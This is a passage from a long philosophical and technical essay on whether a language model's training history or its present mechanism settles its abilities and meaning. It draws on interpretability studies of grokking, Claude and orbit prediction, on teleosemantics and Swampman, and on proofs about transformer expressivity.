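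This may be the right way to assign functions, but a function assigned this way doesn't affect what a thing will do. A can of WD-40 loosens a hinge just as well whatever its maker intended. On the view that only mechanism counts, the later training of a chatbot matters only because it changed the weights.

Grzankowski and colleagues have a second argument that does not rely on history. They consider two models, one trained to answer questions about baseball and the other to give baking advice. Both predict tokens, so "it predicts tokens" cannot explain why the first can name the pitchers who threw no-hitters in the 1970s but cannot help with whisking an egg. Explaining that requires describing the network of associations each model has learned. They compare the mistake of stopping at token prediction to the "gene's-eye view" in biology, which explains evolution entirely by competition between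 genes and so leaves out how whole genomes and organisms work. A critic could answer that the training data explain the difference between the models. The data do explain what caused the difference, but not how the baseball model gets from a question to a name.

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Cameron Buckner, in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), use the term "redescription fallacy" for the general error of arguing that a system cannot have some mental capacity because its operations are "just" statistics, linear algebra or next-token prediction. The same reasoning would imply that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is just hammers striking strings, or that a brain cannot think because it is just neurons firing. The argument would be valid if it came with evidence that nothing fitting the simpler description could have the capacity. There is a proof that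 a single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or, but people who make the argument about language models and reasoning rarely offer a comparable proof.

Millière and Buckner add that the facts people commonly cite about a language model (its architecture, training objective, size and training data) are often not enough to establish what it can do. Careful tests of its behaviour and experiments on its internal workings are also needed.

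### Why this is not behaviourism

Behaviourism here is the view that a system is intelligent if it behaves intelligently, whatever goes on inside. Like the view that only the present mechanism counts, it ignores history, so the two are easy to confuse. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block published a thought experiment that shows how they differ.

Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. A large and clever team has worked out a good reply to everything a questioner might say and stored the replies in memory. The machine finds the reply stored for the conversation so far and prints it. It behaves like an intelligent adult, yet most philosophers agree with Block that it is not intelligent. Block concluded that intelligence depends on the kind of internal processing that produces the behaviour as well as on the behaviour. He called this view psychologism, and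 according to Millière and Buckner, many courses on the philosophy of AI start from it.

The machine's history matters little to that judgement. If gradient descent or chance had filled the memory with the same entries, the machine would still only be looking things up. So Block's case is a problem for behaviourism, but it fits the view that only the present mechanism counts.

No existing chatbot could be a complete version of Block's machine. Even if only ten continuations made sense at each step, a complete table of 100-token sequences would need 10^100 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. A model with a few hundred billion weights has to compress. But it could still answer many test questions from memory. Neural networks can memorise the labels of millions of items even when the labels are random, and a chatbot's training text may well include the questions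 that researchers use to test it. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest assuming that a model is using stored answers unless experiments show otherwise. They think the evidence does show otherwise, because language models also combine learned patterns into new outputs.

The opposite mistake is to demand that the mechanism resemble a human one. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, call this mechanistic chauvinism. They imagine a language model that has learned a general method of addition different from the one people use. On their account, the model is competent at addition, because competence depends on how general and flexible the method is. A giant table of memorised sums would not be competent, because it cannot produce a sum that isn't in it. They accept human abilities as a starting point for research, but not as a condition every other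 system must meet.

Millière and Rathkopf also warn against concluding too much from a model's failure on a test. A researcher can test whether a model can tell good grammar from bad by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", or by measuring which sentence it gives the higher probability. Hu and Frank, whose experiments they cite, found that measuring probabilities often reveals more grammatical ability than asking the question. Answering the question requires the model to perform the additional task of judging the sentences. A model can therefore fail the test even when its mechanism for grammar is present and working.

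### A network that adds by rotation

Researchers understand a few very small networks almost completely. The best-known example adds numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock, where three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with a "clock" of 113 hours, so that 100 + 50 gives 37. The network received two numbers and an equals sign and had to produce the next token. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

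Nanda and colleagues worked out the following procedure from the weights.

1. The network turns each number *a* into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*). Here *w* = 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*, so that adding 113 to *a* leads back to the same point.
2. It combines the two points to get the point for the sum, using identities from school trigonometry such as cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*). This amounts to rotating by one angle and then by the other.
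3. It gives every possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.
4. It repeats this for five different values of *k* and adds up the scores.

The fourth step makes the correct answer score clearly higher than the others. With a single value of *k*, the correct answer scores 1, but some wrong answer always scores 0.998. The network used five values (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the number next to it scores about −2.

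The network could have circles in its weights without using them, so Nanda and colleagues intervened to test whether it did. When they deleted the five key frequencies, the network's accuracy fell to chance. When they deleted the other 95% of frequencies, it performed slightly better. They also replaced the network's output scores with a weighted sum of the five cosine waves, and the error on the test pairs went down. These results make it unlikely that the circles are a by-product of some other method.

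The same network had worked differently earlier in its training. It soon got every training pair right but failed on most unseen pairs, as a memorised table would. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100%, a delayed jump that researchers call grokking. The weights show that the rotation procedure had been developing before the jump, but accuracy on unseen pairs rose only once weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed the interfering memorised answers. The description "trained to predict the token after the equals sign" fits the network at both stages, although it was mostly a lookup table early in training and had a general method after the jump.

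Training still mattered as a cause. Nanda and colleagues found that the jump did not happen without a penalty of this kind, so a small change in the training procedure determined which mechanism the network ended up with.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, questioned whether networks of this kind always find the same procedure. They trained transformers on a 59-hour version of the task. One had ordinary attention. Another had constant attention, so it could only average the two numbers' points and had no easy way to multiply their coordinates. They concluded that the first network used the rotation procedure, which they named the Clock, and that the second had found a different one, which they named the Pizza.

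The Pizza procedure uses the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. To add 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock face, it takes the midpoint between 300° and 90°, which lies in the direction of 15°. That is half of 30°, the position of the correct answer, 1. In general, the midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the answer's angle, so the network can identify the answer by detecting which thin slice of the circle contains the midpoint. The method is weakest for opposite numbers, such as 1 and 7, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. The closer a pair is to being opposite, the weaker the signal for the right answer should be.

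Zhong and colleagues used that prediction to tell the two procedures apart. In the network with constant attention, the score of the correct answer depended strongly on the distance between the two numbers. When the researchers isolated a single circle, the Pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the Clock formula. Using several circles at once compensated for the weak spot, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle may not be on another. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three.

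Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues later disputed this result in *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025). They studied whole groups of neurons together, across hundreds of trained networks and in the original Clock and Pizza models. In both original models, the neurons that share a frequency arranged the inputs in the same flat disc, the shape that the Pizza procedure predicts. They conclude that the Clock procedure is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in training. Five of the same researchers had argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that both kinds of model carry out one abstract algorithm and differ only in low-level detail.

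If they are right, Nanda and colleagues were mistaken about the multiplication in the second step. Their findings about the circles and the key frequencies would still hold, because all the groups find both and the deletion experiments do not depend on how the network combines the two points.

The dispute affects how safely we can infer a network's mechanism from its origin. If networks with different kinds of attention nearly always learn the same procedure for a task, someone who knows the task and the training method can make a good guess at that procedure. The guess is much less safe if small changes in design lead to different procedures. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues themselves found some variety when they gave a network the two numbers side by side, instead of added together, and it arranged the inputs on a doughnut-shaped surface. They regard the disc as a flattened version of the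 doughnut, and they limit their conclusions to modular addition.

### Experiments on Claude

Commercial language models are too large for anyone to work out in full, so researchers look for individual parts and test what they do. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes an example from the AI company Anthropic. Its researchers found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that became strong when a text mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, in any of several languages, or when the model received a picture of it. The pattern reached full strength only for that bridge, so it did not simply stand for bridges or landmarks. When the researchers strengthened it artificially, the model brought every conversation round to the bridge, and named it when asked for the most calorific food at McDonald's.

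The last step matters most, because a pattern that accompanies a topic may not affect the answer. Beckmann and Queloz note that the usual tool for finding such patterns is still debated, since some of the patterns it finds may be statistical artefacts. An intervention partly answers this worry for the bridge pattern, but researchers would have to repeat it for each of the millions of others.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) goes beyond single patterns and investigates the whole procedure Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to predict line breaks in fixed-width text. In such text, a new line begins when the next word will not fit. The model receives tokens of varying length, not an image of the page, so it has to track how many characters the line already contains, how long lines usually are in this text, and how long the next word is.

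They found that the model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a curve. Overlapping patterns of activity each cover one stretch of the curve, much as place cells in an animal's brain each respond to one part of its surroundings. Alexander explains the curve as a compromise between using a separate dimension for every possible count, which would take about 100 dimensions for a line of 100 characters, and using a single dimension, which would be too coarse for accurate comparison. The model's curve uses about six dimensions. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between positions in the text, then twist one curve relative to another, which lets the model compare the current count with the length of the line.

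Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by altering the internal representations and observing the effect on the predicted breaks. They also found strings of characters that disrupt the count, which they compare to visual illusions. If researchers can use an account of the mechanism to produce errors on demand, that is good evidence for the account.

A line break is itself a token, so placing one is literally next-token prediction. The task therefore directly tests the idea that a system trained to predict the next token can only draw on which words tend to follow which. Those patterns would be of little use for a text of unfamiliar width, and the model has a better method, which is to count characters and compare lengths. Counting characters is a modest skill, though, and a mechanism for it is little evidence of whether the same model reasons soundly about medicine or law.

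In July 2026 Anthropic reported a structure with a much wider role. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, takes its central idea from global workspace theory in neuroscience. According to the theory, most of what a brain does is automatic, and only a small part of its content is available throughout the brain at any moment. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes this content as what people can report, control and use in deliberate reasoning. For example, someone can plan a shopping trip without noticing how they keep their balance.

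To look for something similar in Claude, the researchers built a tool called the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. According to MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026), the lens measures how internal activity affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts, and so identifies the concepts the model is ready to put into words. The researchers call the representations of these concepts the J-space. They argue that the model can report the contents of the J-space and use them in flexible reasoning, while most of its processing happens outside it.

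The lens measures effects on the output, which is an advantage over methods that only look for activity correlated with a topic. An average over many contexts can still hide cases in which the same activity plays a different part. The study comes from Anthropic, which makes the model, although it had outside criticism. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, discuss the study from the standpoint of the neuroscientific theory that inspired it. They exchanged several rounds of comments with one of the researchers in May and June 2026, and Anthropic developed the report partly in response to their questions.

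The paper's relevant claim for the dispute over origins is that training produced a division between reportable and automatic processing that no engineer had specified. If the claim holds up, nobody could have inferred that division from the phrase "next-token predictor". The paper's title asks about consciousness, which is a further issue.

### Predicting orbits without Newton

These studies might suggest that a system that predicts something well must have learned how it works. Alexander comes close to this view when he writes that the best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know things about tigers. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on a problem whose answer has been known since the seventeenth century.

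Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on the paths of planets, and it became very good at predicting where a planet would go next. In Newtonian mechanics, the force that moves a planet grows with the masses of the two bodies and shrinks with the square of the distance between them. A model that had learned this law should be able to use it for tasks other than predicting positions. So they gave the trained model a small amount of data on a new task and examined how it extrapolated. They call this an inductive bias probe. The idea is that a small amount of data fits many answers, so the one a system produces shows which assumptions are built into it.

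The model predicted orbits accurately without using Newton's law. It did not extrapolate as the law would require, and when the researchers had it predict forces and searched for the formula that best fitted those predictions, they got a nonsensical law.

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go next without any notion of force. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this comparison to distinguish models that predict what will happen from models that capture why. It also reports that forces did not emerge in the internal representations of a transformer the size of GPT-2, even with 20 billion tokens of training data.

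This result counts against an optimistic reading of Alexander's argument. Success at a training objective cannot show that a mechanism is deep if the objective itself cannot show that it is shallow. The result does not count against the view that the mechanism determines what a system can compute, because Vafa and colleagues reached their conclusion by testing what the trained model had learned, not by pointing out that it was a predictor. Models that did better on the probes also did better after further training on new tasks that depended on the same laws.

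The experiment tested particular transformers trained only on orbits, whereas chatbots are also trained on physics textbooks, so it doesn't show that a model trained to predict can never learn Newton's force law. *From Kepler to Newton* attributes the failure to the models' inductive biases, the assumptions that an architecture and a training method bring to the data. If that is right, a different design could learn the law from the same orbital data.

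## The case that history matters for meaning and as evidence

Two systems with the same weights give the same outputs whatever their pasts, and supporters of the third view can accept this. Some of them hold that a system's past still helps determine what its internal states represent, which makes history part of meaning. Others hold only that the past is evidence about a mechanism nobody has worked out yet. The two claims are independent, and the arguments for them have little in common.

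### Functions that come from past selection

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function. The philosopher Ruth Millikan explains the difference by the heart's history. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, and the noise did nothing to preserve them. On this account, a part's function is what earlier parts of its type did that caused selection to favour them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) notes that the selection usually has to be recent, since a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight. Some versions of the theory count learning as well as natural selection.

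The account explains how a part can malfunction. A damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin still has the function of secreting it, because earlier glands did. A theory of meaning must likewise explain how a representation can be wrong. If a mental state represented whatever caused it, no belief could be mistaken. When a small fox made Joan believe that a cat was present, her belief would mean "a cat or a small fox", and it would be true. On a historical theory, the state represents cats because selection or learning preserved it for carrying information about cats, so the fox triggers it in error.

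History does not always settle what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north, and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet held nearby can lead them up into oxygen-rich water, which kills them. The magnets have then misrepresented the bacteria's surroundings if their function is to indicate low-oxygen conditions, but not if it is to indicate the local magnetic field. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought the bacteria's history left both descriptions open, because the magnets indicated low-oxygen conditions by indicating the magnetic field. Millikan looks instead at the part of the organism that uses the signal. The swimming mechanism helped earlier bacteria only when the signal led them to low-oxygen conditions, so on her view the signal represents those conditions.

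The main rival account comes from Robert Cummins, who in 1975 defined a part's function as its present contribution to some activity of the whole system. Suppose a fault in the exclusive-or network raises the threshold of *h*2 from 1.5 to 2.5, so that *h*2 never fires. The network now outputs 1 when both inputs are on, so it computes ordinary "or". On Cummins's account, *h*2 has no function because it contributes nothing. If Millikan's account extends to training, and someone trained the network to compute exclusive-or, *h*2 still has the function of detecting when both inputs are on and is failing to perform it.

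Millikan's and Cummins's accounts both give the same four outputs for the faulty network, but Millikan's adds a standard for calling one of them a mistake. Some of Cummins's supporters reply that biology doesn't need such a standard, and others that a malfunction is only a statistically unusual way of working. Either way, Cummins's kind of analysis is enough to explain what the network does with an input.

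### Swampman

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning destroyed his body in a swamp and, by coincidence, turned a nearby dead tree into a molecule-for-molecule copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and goes on writing philosophy. Davidson said that Swampman could not recognise the friends, because he had never met them, and that his words meant nothing, because he had never learned them.

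Davidson reached this conclusion from his own view that meaning depends on past contact with the things a speaker talks about. Philosophers have since used the story mostly against theories like Millikan's, which imply that a creature with no history of selection has a heart with no function and thoughts about nothing. Godfrey-Smith (1998) says in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)* that such theories are controversial because they make the content of present thoughts depend on the past. Cummins's account avoids this difficulty because Swampman's heart contributes to his circulation from its first beat, and his perceptual states help him avoid trees.

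Supporters of the historical theories reply that their theories describe the real nature of representation, which may differ from what people recognise in everyday life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with water, which people identified for thousands of years without knowing its composition. Swampman might then resemble a thinker in the way that some other clear liquid might resemble water. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because water's composition explains how it behaves now, whereas Swampman has none of Davidson's history and still behaves exactly as Davidson would have. In *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, Lalor (1998) takes a middle position, allowing Swampman's states to come to have content but requiring that the content rest on structures that persist for the right kind of causal reason.

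Theories that tie meaning to history do not imply that Swampman and Davidson differ in what tasks they can do. Asked to multiply 17 by 6, Swampman writes "102", as Davidson would have done. The two have the same mechanism, so they would respond alike to any other question, leaving aside chance events in the brain. Someone who denies that Swampman's "102" stands for a number must still accept that he writes the right digits.

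Some philosophers think that what a system computes depends on what its states mean, or on what it has the function of computing. If meaning or function depends on history, Swampman's brain at first computes nothing. Gualtiero Piccinini also defines computation by function, but he takes function to be a present causal contribution, so on his account Swampman computes from the start. The two accounts differ on which physical processes count as computation, but not on which outputs follow from which inputs.

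### Dretske on learning

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske asks whether the meaning of an internal state ever helps to explain what an animal does. A soprano's high note can shatter a glass, but the meaning of the word she sings plays no part. Perhaps brain states also have their effects only through their physical properties.

Dretske's answer depends on learning. A bird that eats a monarch butterfly gets sick and afterwards avoids butterflies that look like it. Before the bird got sick, some state in its brain already indicated the monarch's wing pattern. Because the state indicated that pattern, learning connected it to turning away. What the state indicated is therefore part of the reason this bird now turns away.

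If the bird had instead inherited the avoidance, what its ancestors' brain states indicated would explain why birds with this wiring survived, but what its own states indicated would have played no part in shaping its wiring. Similarly, a thermostat's metal strip indicates the temperature, but it controls the furnace because an engineer understood this and connected the two. Dretske concluded that only learning, not evolution or design, lets the meaning of an individual's own states explain its behaviour.

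According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he had made the stronger claim in 1986 that a creature must be able to learn in order to represent anything determinate. This seems to imply that an innate perceptual system could never misrepresent anything, which is hard to believe. By 1988 he required learning only for content that explains behaviour.

We can use Cummins's account to test this narrower claim too. A Swampbird that has the same brain by chance avoids the same butterflies as the bird that learned. An analysis of the present contributions of their parts explains equally well how each bird detects the butterfly and turns away. Dretske also asks why the detecting state came to control that movement. We can answer that only by looking at each bird's history, and the answers for the two birds differ.

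Trained networks seem closer to Dretske's learned case than to his designed one. Gradient descent strengthens a connection when doing so reduces error, and whether it does often depends on what the activity the connection carries indicates about the right answer. But if someone copies the weights to a second computer, that computer has never learned anything, so whether meaning explains its behaviour depends on whether the copy counts as the same individual as the original.

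### Whether training gives a language model's states meaning

Bender and Koller argued that language models could not learn meaning because of how they were trained. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) use training history to reach the opposite conclusion. A language model works with vectors, which are lists of numbers. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how such a list could be about dogs or uranium, and not merely about how words occur together. Stevan Harnad posed an earlier version of this problem when he asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from only a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, since every definition would lead only to more symbols.

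Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that giving a language model eyes or a body would not be enough to settle what its representations are about, because connecting a word to an image inside the system only connects one representation to another and leaves open what the image is about. They imagine an implant that records everything millions of people see, hear and do. A model trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would have rich sensory representations, but like a language model, it would be learning from records of other people's contact with the world.

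A match in structure is not enough to establish meaning either. Researchers have estimated the coordinates of cities from language models' internal representations with better than chance accuracy, so those representations partly mirror geography. But it is always easy to find some mapping between two sets of things, and a theory of meaning has to explain why only one mapping counts.

The final version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026) gives two conditions for an internal state to be about something. The state must be causally connected to that thing in a way that carries information about it, and selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information.

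In a later summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière explain how a language model could meet both conditions. People write about the world, so their text carries information about it. The connection is indirect, but so is most people's connection to quarks and ancient cities, which they know only through books, instruments and other people. Training after the next-token stage can supply the selection. When developers train a model to be factually accurate, internal states that help it answer truthfully persist because they carry information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière add, more tentatively, that next-token prediction alone may sometimes be enough. A model trained only to predict legal moves in a board game may develop states that track the board, because tracking it improves the predictions.

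Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that such a history gets its connection to the world from the people who rate the model's answers. Theories like Millikan's were convincing for animals whose states helped them to feed or flee, but selection in a language model favours whatever counts as good language. This is a serious objection to the argument from fine-tuning. If raters reward an answer because it sounds right, training may preserve states that track what raters believe, and the model would be representing their opinions. The objection has less force when a model is rewarded for writing programs that pass their tests, since nobody's opinion of the program affects the score. But that reward would at most ground states about programs, and would do little to ground words like "bear".

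Coelho Mollo and Millière say they are not claiming that language models understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) addresses what grounding achieves if it is not evidence of understanding. Grounding provides a standard for saying that a state is about uranium and that it is sometimes wrong, but it adds no ability, because the same weights would give the same answers without any history of selection.

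### Origin as a clue to a hidden mechanism

The second claim about history, which doesn't depend on any theory of meaning, is that scientists trying to discover how a brain does something should treat the brain's origin as evidence, alongside recordings and behaviour. Elber-Dorozko argues for this in *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*. She accepts that two systems with different histories can do something in the same way, and that history may have no part in defining what a system computes.

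She is criticising a popular method in neuroscience. Researchers train a network on a task that brains can perform, then compare its activity with that of neurons. If the two correlate, they treat the network as a model of how the brain does the task. In her main example, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in pictures without giving it any neural data. Activity in its top layer predicted about half the variation in the responses of individual neurons in a high-level visual area of monkeys. The researchers explained this partly by origin, since evolution and development had also shaped that area to recognise objects.

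Elber-Dorozko argues that the two origins are less alike than this suggests. A network trained for one task is shaped only by the demands of that task. Many human abilities are side effects of other abilities, or small parts of broader ones, and the demands of those other abilities also affect how the brain works. She imagines a scientist who has never seen a lightbulb, notices that it gives off heat, and builds a radiator to explain how it does so. The radiator heats just as well, and both devices warm up when connected to electricity. But the scientist has missed that a lightbulb produces heat through a mechanism designed to produce light.

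The same thing can happen when a trained task is too narrow. A network trained only to tell zebras from tigers might call anything black and white a zebra. People are unlikely to use that rule, because they also have to tell zebras from chessboards and pedestrian crossings. Similarly, we shouldn't expect a program designed only for chess to play as people do, because human brains did not evolve for chess. In another version of the paper, *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, Elber-Dorozko considers the reply that chess experts might develop a dedicated mechanism through practice. She thinks this is possible but poorly supported by the evidence on how learning chess affects the brain, and very unlikely for beginners.

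Correlation with neurons is weak evidence against such doubts. A statistical test for correlation checks only whether two quantities are related at all, and any procedure that performs a task will probably be related to the task's inputs and outputs. Very different procedures can therefore all correlate with the same neurons. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how misleading such evidence can be by applying standard neuroscientific methods to a microprocessor that ran video games. They found transistors that appeared to be specific to *Donkey Kong*, although the chip's designers had not made any transistors for that game. Elber-Dorozko and Yonatan Loewenstein built a model of decision-making that did not represent the value of each action, and standard analyses still indicated that it did.

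Rosa Cao and Yamins had already suggested in 2022 that a sufficiently difficult task may have so few solutions that any two systems that solve it will be alike in important ways. Elber-Dorozko's counterexample is the chess computer Deep Blue, which is believed to play quite differently from people. This shows that difficulty does not guarantee similarity, but Deep Blue was an engineered program, so it is weak evidence about how often training produces a brain-like solution. She also accepts that models built for a single task have sometimes been right about brains. One such model correctly describes how certain birds locate a sound from the delay between its arrival at each ear. She thinks such models are more likely to be right when evolution or learning has optimised the ability separately from others.

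If two systems have different origins, her argument supports inferring that their mechanisms probably differ, but not that their abilities do, since the radiator and the lightbulb both give off heat.

### Signs that training would produce anyway

Training history can also change how strongly a behaviour counts as evidence. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch make this point about signs of feeling in language models. People have written at length about pain, fear and pleasure, so a system trained on human text will produce human-like signs of feeling whether or not it feels anything. If a model writes that it is afraid, its training is enough to explain the sentence. An animal that protects a wound has not learned to do so from descriptions of people in pain, so its behaviour is harder to explain as imitation.

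The argument from mimicry is about evidence, and it leaves open whether any model has feelings. It is strong against a model's descriptions of itself and much weaker against success on new problems. A model can write "I worked this out carefully" without having worked anything out, because that sentence is common in human writing. But to reliably get the right answer to a long, unfamiliar calculation, it needs some procedure for computing it, and imitating how people talk about calculation isn't enough. Memorised exam questions fall in between, since a correct answer may only be a copy.

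### When origin is fair evidence

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim solely by how someone came to believe it. The chemist August Kekulé said the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream does not count against the structure, which chemists have confirmed by other means. But before anyone had tested the idea, it would have been reasonable to think that most theories from daydreams are wrong.

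The same standard applies to arguments about AI. A system's origin is fair evidence about its mechanism when some origins make that mechanism more likely than others do and nobody has examined the mechanism directly. It is a fallacy to treat the origin as proof, or to give it the same weight after better evidence has arrived.

An invented example shows how the weight shifts. Suppose a network can tell zebras from tigers, and an investigator wants to know whether it uses shape or colour. From past experience, she thinks that 10% of networks trained only on these two animals use shape, compared with 60% of networks trained on thousands of kinds of object. By Bayes' rule, each new result changes the odds as follows:

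odds after the result = odds before × P(result | shape) / P(result | colour).

She first shows the network a picture of a zebra painted orange, and it answers "zebra". A network that uses shape would do this 95% of the time, and one that uses colour 5% of the time, so the odds that the network uses shape rise by a factor of 19. She then switches off the units that respond to colour, and the network remains just as accurate. This has a 90% chance of happening if the network uses shape and a 5% chance if it uses colour, which multiplies the odds by a further 18. The calculation assumes that an error in one test does not make an error in the other more likely.

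| Training | Chance of using shape, from origin alone | After the orange zebra | After both tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebras and tigers only | 10% | 68% | 97% |
| Thousands of kinds of object | 60% | 97% | 99.8% |

At the start, the network's origin makes a difference of 50 percentage points. After both tests, it makes a difference of less than 3.

Now suppose the network can also generate text, has learned from human explanations, and produces the statement that it used the animal's shape. If it would produce that statement 80% of the time whichever method it used, the statement does not change the odds, which is the point of the argument from mimicry. Weak tests also leave the estimates heavily dependent on the network's origin. If the orange zebra were the only test, and the answer "zebra" were only twice as likely from a network that used shape, the estimates would be 18% and 75%, and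 the training record would still be the investigator's best evidence.

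## What an architecture can compute and what training can find

A training record is only evidence about a network's mechanism, but some limits follow with certainty from the architecture. A single threshold unit cannot compute exclusive-or with any weights, and theorists have proved comparable results about transformers. These limits hold however the system is trained, which matters for the first disputed point, whether training bounds the class of computations a system can carry out. Training imposes other limits, which can prevent a system from performing tasks that its architecture could express.

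### One pass through a transformer

A transformer chooses each token by passing the text so far through a fixed stack of layers. Within a layer, the computations at all positions run in parallel, and only the next layer can build on their results. A transformer with 100 layers therefore performs 100 rounds of computation in sequence, whether the prompt has ten tokens or 100,000, though a longer prompt means more work in each round.

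Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, turned this observation into a theorem by comparing transformers with circuits made of threshold gates. These gates resemble the units of the exclusive-or network. Each counts how many of its inputs are on and compares the count with a fixed number. TC0 is the class of problems that such circuits can solve with a depth that stays the same for inputs of any length and a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer answering in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. Their proof covers every setting of the weights, so the limit is on what the architecture can express.

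The proof assumes that the number of digits in each number inside the transformer grows only as the logarithm of the input length. For a million tokens, each number has some small multiple of 20 binary digits, which is enough to identify any position in the text but not to encode the whole text. The assumption matters because earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer can relied on unlimited precision. Real systems use a fixed 16 or 32 binary digits, which is even more restrictive for very long inputs.

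Problems that probably lie outside TC0 include following a ball under one of five cups through any number of swaps, and working out whether a conclusion follows from a long list of rules such as "if A and B, then C". Both claims depend on conjectures that most complexity theorists believe but nobody has proved.

The cups also show that the limit can be mild in practice. A model could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then the pairs into fours, and so on. A thousand swaps would take 10 rounds of combining, and a million would take 20, so a model with enough layers could handle any list that fits in its prompt. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that their limits apply only to sufficiently long inputs. Theorists don't expect a comparable shortcut for the list of rules. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) warn in their survey of such theorems, *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, that small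 choices about attention and precision in the mathematical model can significantly change what a transformer can express.

A system's origin may still affect this limit indirectly. Engineers favour transformers partly because their parallel layout allows fast training on huge amounts of text, and that layout also keeps the number of serial steps fixed. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits. If so, the need to train at scale has influenced which architecture engineers build, and therefore what the system can express.

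### Writing out the steps

The theorem does not cover a model that reads its own output. When a model writes a token and reads it back, a result from the last layer becomes input to the first, and the model can build on it in another full pass. In the cups problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap, so each pass only has to apply one swap.

A second paper, *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), shows that how much this helps depends on how the number of intermediate tokens grows with the length of the input, *n*.

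| Intermediate tokens | What transformers can express |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log *n* | At most, problems solvable with working memory of about log *n* |
| About *n* | Every task a finite-state machine can do, such as following the cups, and possibly more |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. Such problems are usually called "efficiently solvable". A transformer that writes out enough intermediate steps can therefore express any efficient yes-or-no computation. In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps and using attention to look up what the machine last wrote at a given place.

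These results again assume that precision grows only with the logarithm of the total length, which now includes the tokens the model has written. The constructions also use an idealised form of attention that averages equally over the positions it selects, and a slightly generalised version of the normalising step inside each layer. The upper limits in the table do not need these last two assumptions. *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) later studies how computational power depends on the number of steps, and makes the same assumption about precision.

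The results undermine the argument that a text predictor can never reason because it does a fixed amount of computation per token. The premise is roughly right for one token, although the computation grows with the length of the text, but the conclusion doesn't follow for a system that can write many tokens. But Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model may take far too much computation to be practical. They also prove only that suitable weights exist, not that any training would find them.

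### Parity over a hidden subset

A version of parity is a clear example of a function that a network can compute but gradient descent cannot find. Someone secretly chooses a subset of the *n* positions in a string of bits. The label of a string is 1 if it has an odd number of ones at the chosen positions, and 0 otherwise. The learner sees random strings with their labels and must predict the labels of new ones. For example, if the strings have five bits and the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, then 10110 has three ones at those positions and gets the label 1, while 11010 has two and gets 0.

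A small network can do this for any subset by extending the counting method of the exclusive-or network. Let *hj* fire if at least *j* of the chosen bits are on, and let the output fire if

*h*1 − *h*2 + *h*3 − *h*4 + … ≥ 0.5.

The sum of a string's bits modulo 2 is 1 when the number of ones is odd and 0 when it is even. For strings of 50 bits, a neural network needs at most 50 hidden units to compute this sum.

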